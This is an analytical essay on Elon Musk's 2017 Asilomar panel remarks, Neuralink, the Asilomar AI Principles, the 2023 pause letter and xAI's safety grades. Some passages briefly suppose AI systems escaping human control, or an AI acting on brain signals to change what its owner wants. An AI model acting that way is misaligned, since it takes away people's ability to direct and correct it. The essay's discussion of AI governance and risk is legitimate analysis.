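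Russell thinks AI safety has to come from how people design the machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the standard approach, giving an AI a fixed objective to maximize, is the basic mistake. Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI* summarizes his alternative as machines that defer to people on questions of value and recognize that their own knowledge is incomplete. Such a machine would ask before doing something drastic, and its owner could type "no" on a keyboard. If it had the wrong fixed objective instead, it would have no reason to obey, however quickly the answer arrived. Russell also remarks in the book that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake.

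Musk has a good reply in his own comparison with the brain. In 2018 he said that people imagine the thinking part of themselves is in charge, but that the limbic system mostly is, and the cortex works to keep it happy (remarks collected at organism.earth). The limbic system can't do algebra or book a flight, but it supplies hunger, fear and affection, and the far more capable cortex works out how to act on them. If a crude layer can set the goals of a clever one in every human brain, perhaps people could set the goals of a superintelligence.

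That answers the objection that a slower mind can never direct a faster one. It also makes the implant much less necessary, because if the human layer only has to set goals, a microphone will probably be enough. Goals are short, and ten bits per second is 600 bits a minute, enough to pick out one option from 2^600. People who share a language and a history can also convey a great deal in a sentence.

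The comparison leaves out why the cortex serves the limbic system. The two evolved together in the same body, and neither survives without the other. An AI in a data centre doesn't depend on its owner's survival in this way. Its developers would have to align its goals with what people want, which is the problem Russell was writing about, and connecting the AI to a person's motor cortex doesn't solve it.

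A faster link might help with part of that problem. A machine that is unsure what people want has to learn it from what they say and do, and brain signals could add evidence that speech leaves out. Musk made roughly this case in 2026, when he said that faster human communication would improve alignment between people and machines, and that otherwise an AI dealing with people would be like a person talking to trees. But as Jiang notes, software may detect a preference before the person has decided whether to stand by it. An AI that acted on such signals could follow impulses its owner would have rejected. If the link also writes to the brain, the AI may change what its owner wants.

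### Who would have the AI?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist who had helped to organise the conference, asked about Musk's other condition, democratizing the outcome. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had observed the day before that people care about their relative income as well as their absolute income. Brynjolfsson asked whether AI tends towards winner-take-all, so that whoever is ahead can pull further ahead, or whether more democratic access was possible. He also asked what mechanisms would bring about the shared prosperity Musk hoped for.

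It was the right question, because Musk had described a result without a way of reaching it, and brain implants wouldn't supply one. Two people with identical implants are not equals if one owns a data centre and the other pays for a monthly subscription. If Musk was right that the last stretch might take only days, a lead of a week could be decisive. Equality would also require nearly everyone to accept brain surgery, since those who refused would be at a disadvantage.

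"Democratization" of AI can mean sharing its benefits or sharing control over it. A company can let a billion people use its model while still deciding what the model will do for them and when to withdraw it. If the company instead releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model, and the company can't take that control back.

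Bostrom had already worked through much of this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017. He found that sharing code and research would probably do good in the short run, mainly by making useful software available to more people, though free software helps only those with the hardware and skill to run it. In the long run, he argued, openness may make a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI, but it also keeps competitors close together, so none has the lead it would need to slow down safely. He was more favorable to openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, which lets outsiders help and monitor the project without helping rivals catch up.

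So Musk's remedy for dictatorship could make an accident more likely, and it also makes AI easier to misuse. If a billion people had a system that could help design a pathogen, and one in a million wanted to use it that way, a thousand people could try. Musk himself described a similar danger in 2018, when he told Axios that somebody could build a swarm of assassin drones very cheaply from face-recognition chips and standard parts, with no new technology.

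Concentrating AI in a few hands reduces the number of possible attackers but leaves everyone else dependent on the people who control it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, but still objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and what research is allowed. Chatham House goes further, saying that only wider access can mitigate this risk. That seems too strong, since courts, antitrust law and elections also restrain powerful companies, though they might not restrain a company that had a superintelligence.

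Five months before Asilomar, Krakovna (2016), one of FLI's founders, argued for a compromise in which some parts of AI research would be open and others closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar argument about models with public weights. It holds that openness is worth having where people can manage the risks, but that without the ability to monitor and respond to misuse, "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety".

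Some version of this compromise is more convincing than Musk's position on the panel. Musk was right that a monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous, and wide sharing makes sense for systems whose worst misuse a society can survive and repair. But it is unwise for a system that could help one person kill millions, because the defenders would have to succeed every time. For those systems, requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses the AI, with outside inspectors, addresses Acton's worry better than giving everyone a copy.

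### Neuralink

Musk already had a company working on the interface he was recommending. He had founded Neuralink in 2016, according to Vance's LIFE magazine cover story, *The Merge*, but the public didn't learn of it until late March 2017, about eleven weeks after the panel. Metz reported that it had $100 million in backing. FLI's programme didn't mention the company, so much of the audience probably didn't know that Musk had a commercial interest in this part of his answer.

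Musk may also have had colleagues at the conference. Conn's caption to the conference photograph lists Philip Sabes, a neuroscientist, next to Paul Merolla, a chip designer. Both belonged to the company's founding team, which became public that spring. The caption doesn't give their employers, but they had probably joined by January, because the company was already some months old and Sabes's presence at an AI conference would otherwise be odd.

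None of this makes the argument wrong, and Musk may well have founded Neuralink because he believed what he said on stage. In 2018 he described the company's long-term aim in the same terms, as "symbiosis with artificial intelligence" that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence. He thought this was possible in about a decade.

Eight of those ten years have passed, and Neuralink is still a medical company. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive its implant. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. He could then move a cursor by thinking about it. In a separate trial, the implant turns imagined speech into audible words, though Myle noted in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible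 Words* that peer-reviewed data were still to come.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, the late stage meant to show whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by then. Silverman stressed in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA had approved the trial, not the implant, which remains experimental. The device lets people control computers but doesn't restore movement or natural speech. Selling it to healthy people who want to keep up with AI would need a different justification, because they would be taking the surgical risk without an illness to relieve.

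Musk still connects Neuralink with AI, but he now promises less. *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reported that in June 2026 he spoke of restoring sight and speech and of "superhuman cybernetic abilities". In September he said that even a friendly AI, willing to serve people, would find them painfully slow to talk to. At Asilomar, the interface was supposed to tie AI to human will. In 2026, Musk started from an AI that was already friendly and offered the interface as a way to communicate with it faster.

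His hopes for humanity's role have also changed. In 2018 he called people "the biological bootloader for AI", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system, and said the best outcome was to merge with AI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that he now thought humanity could count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success, although he remained concerned about safety.

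## The Asilomar AI Principles and Musk's support for them

Musk offered two remedies on the panel, but only one has a counterpart in the Asilomar AI Principles, which he publicly supported three weeks later. Under principle 14, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", which is close to his hope for widely shared AI. The principles don't mention the other remedy, brain-computer interfaces. FLI wrote the first draft, and its account of the drafting doesn't mention Musk.

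### How the participants arrived at 23 statements

FLI started from other groups' reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI. By its own account, it made a long list of views on how people should manage the technology, then looked for overlaps to draft principles. Before the meeting, it surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and it revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all participants on every version and kept 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

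The 90% threshold is high, but it applies to each principle separately. With about 150 participants, 15 people could reject a principle and it would still pass. Across all 23 principles, that allows 345 rejections, more than two per person, so in theory every participant could have rejected at least one. In practice, the same few skeptics probably rejected the same few principles. The method also favors vague wording, because the version that commits people to the least is the most likely to reach 90%.

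Scott Alexander took part in the lunch session on the wording of the principles. On Slate Star Codex, he called most of them "generic platitudes", such as that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. At Alexander's table, a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answers. Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows", so participants evidently disagreed a good deal about the wording, though the final text doesn't show it.

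Signers of the Principles interpreted Principle 19 differently. It states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as worded, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He was much more worried about job loss, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill, than about an AI deciding to kill by itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. It is therefore impossible to tell from a signature alone, including Musk's, what the signer expects of AI.

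### The five principles closest to Musk's concerns

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three groups. The first five are about research, including its goal, its funding, and how researchers should deal with policymakers and each other. The next thirteen are about ethics and values, including safety, privacy, and the use of AI in court. The last five are about longer-term issues, including superintelligence.

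Principle 5 is that developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis had raised the same worry on the panel. According to Alexander, the participants, who were mostly American and European, realized they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, so they couldn't do much about a race between countries. Principle 18 is about an arms race, but only in lethal autonomous weapons.

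Under principle 16, "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which leaves them free to delegate a great deal. FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo Australia that he already let Google Maps choose his route, but that he had recently sat in traffic for an hour while the app kept predicting a 48-minute trip. Eventually he ignored it and drove home another way. Aguirre could overrule the app because he could see that the cars weren't moving, but someone relying on a superintelligence might have no such clue that it was wrong.

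Under Principle 21, people must plan for and reduce the risks of AI, especially catastrophic ones, in proportion to "their expected impact", which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 0.1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so even a signer who thought the risk was that low was committed to a very large effort. But signers could choose their own estimates of the probability, and they disagreed about it.

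Principle 22 is the closest to Musk's "matter of days" remark. Under it, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Most of the Principles use "should", but this is one of three that use "must". Nobody defined "strict", and the word "designed" leaves a loophole, since a company whose coding assistant happens to speed up the company's AI research could argue that it never designed the assistant to improve itself.

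Principle 23 is that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Musk had warned on the panel about a small group becoming dictators, and this principle addresses the same fear. But it restricts the purpose of superintelligence, not its ownership, so one company could build it alone and still claim to be doing so for everyone.

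### What is missing, and who objected

Musk had told the panel that AI needed a regulator, but none of the Principles calls for one, or for a pause in development. The closest is principle 3, on "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates, so developers could ignore it without consequences.

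Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who had attended, replied that norms can work without legal force. He said that the United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but obeyed it anyway, because breaking such a strong norm would be too damaging. Lin qualified this with "so far", and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine.

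FLI's leaders also thought the Principles were insufficient. In July, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that "aspirational principles alone are not enough" if nobody puts them into practice. They linked five of the Principles, including 5 and 21, to Musk's request to US governors for a regulator. The aims match, but a person could sign all 23 Principles and still oppose any regulator.

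Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had been at the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) objects that the two transparency principles cover only the causes of harm and the use of AI in court. Hibbard wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works. Otherwise the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the vague parts of the Principles fairly. A company could claim to share prosperity, for instance, while its owners became enormously rich and the people it had put out of work lived on subsistence payments. Another of his objections applies to Musk's remedy as much as to the Principles. He feared that technology for enhancing brains would turn inequality of wealth into inequality of intelligence, and might eventually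 split humanity into several species.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object mainly to the process. They argue that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build AI set the terms of the debate and left the public to react afterwards. They also observe that FLI reversed the order the biologists of the 1970s had followed, publishing its principles in 2017 and asking for a pause only in 2023. This is a good criticism of the meeting, but it is less fair to Musk in 2017, because companies are supposed to favor voluntary principles as a way of avoiding regulation, and he was asking for regulation. Blue and Hogan also go too far in claiming that the Principles rest on the assumption that superintelligence will come, since Weld signed them and plainly didn't assume it.

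### Musk's signature and tweets

FLI released the Principles on 30 January 2017. The next day, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (Cuthbertson, 2017) reported that both men had pledged their support. More than 800 people had signed by the time of GeekWire's first report. At least five of the nine panelists eventually signed: Musk, Hassabis, Kurzweil, Russell and Tallinn.

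Musk also tweeted about the Principles on the day they were released (Boyle, 2017, *Should we hook up AI to our brains?*), and went on to endorse putting AI into devices that connect to the brain. Replying to a comment, he wrote that making sure AI augments human abilities was "critical to the future of humanity", according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Thinks We Will Have To Use AI This Way* (2017). He had recently told another user that an announcement about such a device might come "next month".

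Within a day, Musk had attached his own remedy to the principles, which didn't include it. One Slashdot commenter pointed out that Tesla was trying to replace drivers with AI, not augment them. This hardly contradicts Musk's position, because he worried about AI that could dominate people, and principle 16 allows people to hand over the driving.

Musk's signature and tweets were modest support, particularly next to the $10 million he had pledged to FLI two years earlier. They still mattered because his name brought attention that a list of computer scientists would not have attracted. The Principles now have 5,720 signatures. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a proposed resolution of support, divides the same total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, or about 31%, and 3,923 others.

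California's legislature had already endorsed the Principles on 30 August 2018, when it unanimously adopted a resolution of support, ACR 215. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the endorsement historic but acknowledged that the Principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman behind the resolution, said it would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, although the Principles include race avoidance.

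### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

Six years after Asilomar, Musk signed a much more demanding document, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Dated 22 March, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers quoted principle 20, on managing advanced AI with appropriate care, and said that "this level of planning and management is not happening". They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, a government moratorium if the laboratories refused, and new regulators able to track very capable systems. Kahn (2023) reported the early number of signatures in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the total later passed 31,000.

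Musk had already set up a competitor, X.AI Corporation. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a Nevada business filing that came to light in April shows that he founded it on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. He announced xAI on 12 July, during the six months for which he had asked other companies to pause. Pastis (2023) remarked that Musk had often voiced concern about AI's dangers but had never before gone into AI on his own.

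Musk can easily be accused of inconsistency. He signed a letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have held back OpenAI, the leader, and given a newcomer time to catch up. The letter also said that the big decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but Musk then became one of the people making those decisions.

Musk said in his defense that human-level AI was coming anyway and he wanted a say in how it turned out. It also counts in his favor that the letter asked every laboratory to stop together, and none did. xAI did not break the letter's terms during those six months either. Its first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4.

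This defense doesn't excuse the secrecy. People who saw Musk's name on the letter would reasonably have taken him for a worried outsider, and they were entitled to know that he had just founded an AI company. Principle 4 calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among developers, and he could have met it by disclosing the company in one sentence.

### xAI's safety record

Musk's argument for joining the race works only if his company is more careful than its rivals. The best public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade the leading developers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, came seventh of nine in the July 2026 edition and failed, scoring 0.65 on a scale where a D is worth 1. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published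 that December, had ranked it fourth of eight with a D. The last three columns below are from the July 2026 edition.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | B- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | D |

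The safety frameworks column covers companies' written policies for managing dangerous capabilities, so it is relevant to principles 21 and 22. xAI got a D in that column. Between the two editions, its grades fell from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance and accountability.

The index has limits as a test of safety. The graders rely on public information and what companies choose to tell them, and 10 of the 35 indicators in the December edition were about information sharing. A careful but secretive company would score badly, though secrecy is itself a failing under principle 4. FLI also campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it may judge anyone trying to build it harshly, but that would apply to xAI's rivals as well.

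Other critics had reached a similar view before SpaceX, which had bought xAI, went public. A group of AI safety nonprofits wrote a letter arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company, according to WIRED. Guidelight AI Standards, founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, co-wrote the letter.

Other signatories' companies have not done well either. Research leaders at Google DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed the Principles, and both companies got a C in July 2026. On existential safety, the part of the index closest to principle 21, six of the nine companies failed and none scored above a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported FLI's finding that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. This fits what Musk told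 the governors in 2017, that competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep. But xAI's grades are much lower than those of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which face the same competition.

Musk's 2026 proposal that the leading companies review each other's models is closer to principle 5 than one would expect from xAI's grades, because such reviews would be the kind of active cooperation the signers had in mind.

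### Human control and the benefit of all

Under Principle 16, humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. This principle is harder for Musk to meet, because he now expects humans to lose control of AI within about ten years. Predicting this doesn't breach the principle, and he may regret the outcome he predicts, but he is helping to build the systems that he thinks will take that choice away from people.

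The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. FLI counts 134,015 signatures, more than 23 times as many as the Principles have. Musk does not seem to have signed it, which is unsurprising given his view that nobody can stop superintelligence. The statement is much stricter than principle 23, which requires developers to have good intentions but does not require scientific consensus or public consent.

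In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI over an issue close to principle 23. He claimed that the laboratory, which he had helped found as a nonprofit, had abandoned its mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit and was pursuing profit instead. Jurors rejected the suit in May 2026, but their verdict on his legal claims doesn't settle whether OpenAI has lived up to the principle.

Musk also probably would not have run OpenAI very differently. OpenAI says that when its founders discussed creating a for-profit company in late 2017, less than a year after he signed the Principles, he wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against him, so it had good reason to choose the most damaging facts. Musk can fairly answer an accusation of hypocrisy about the lawsuit by saying that xAI was never a charity and so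 broke no promise to donors. But under principle 23, a company has the same duty whether or not it promised to serve all of humanity.
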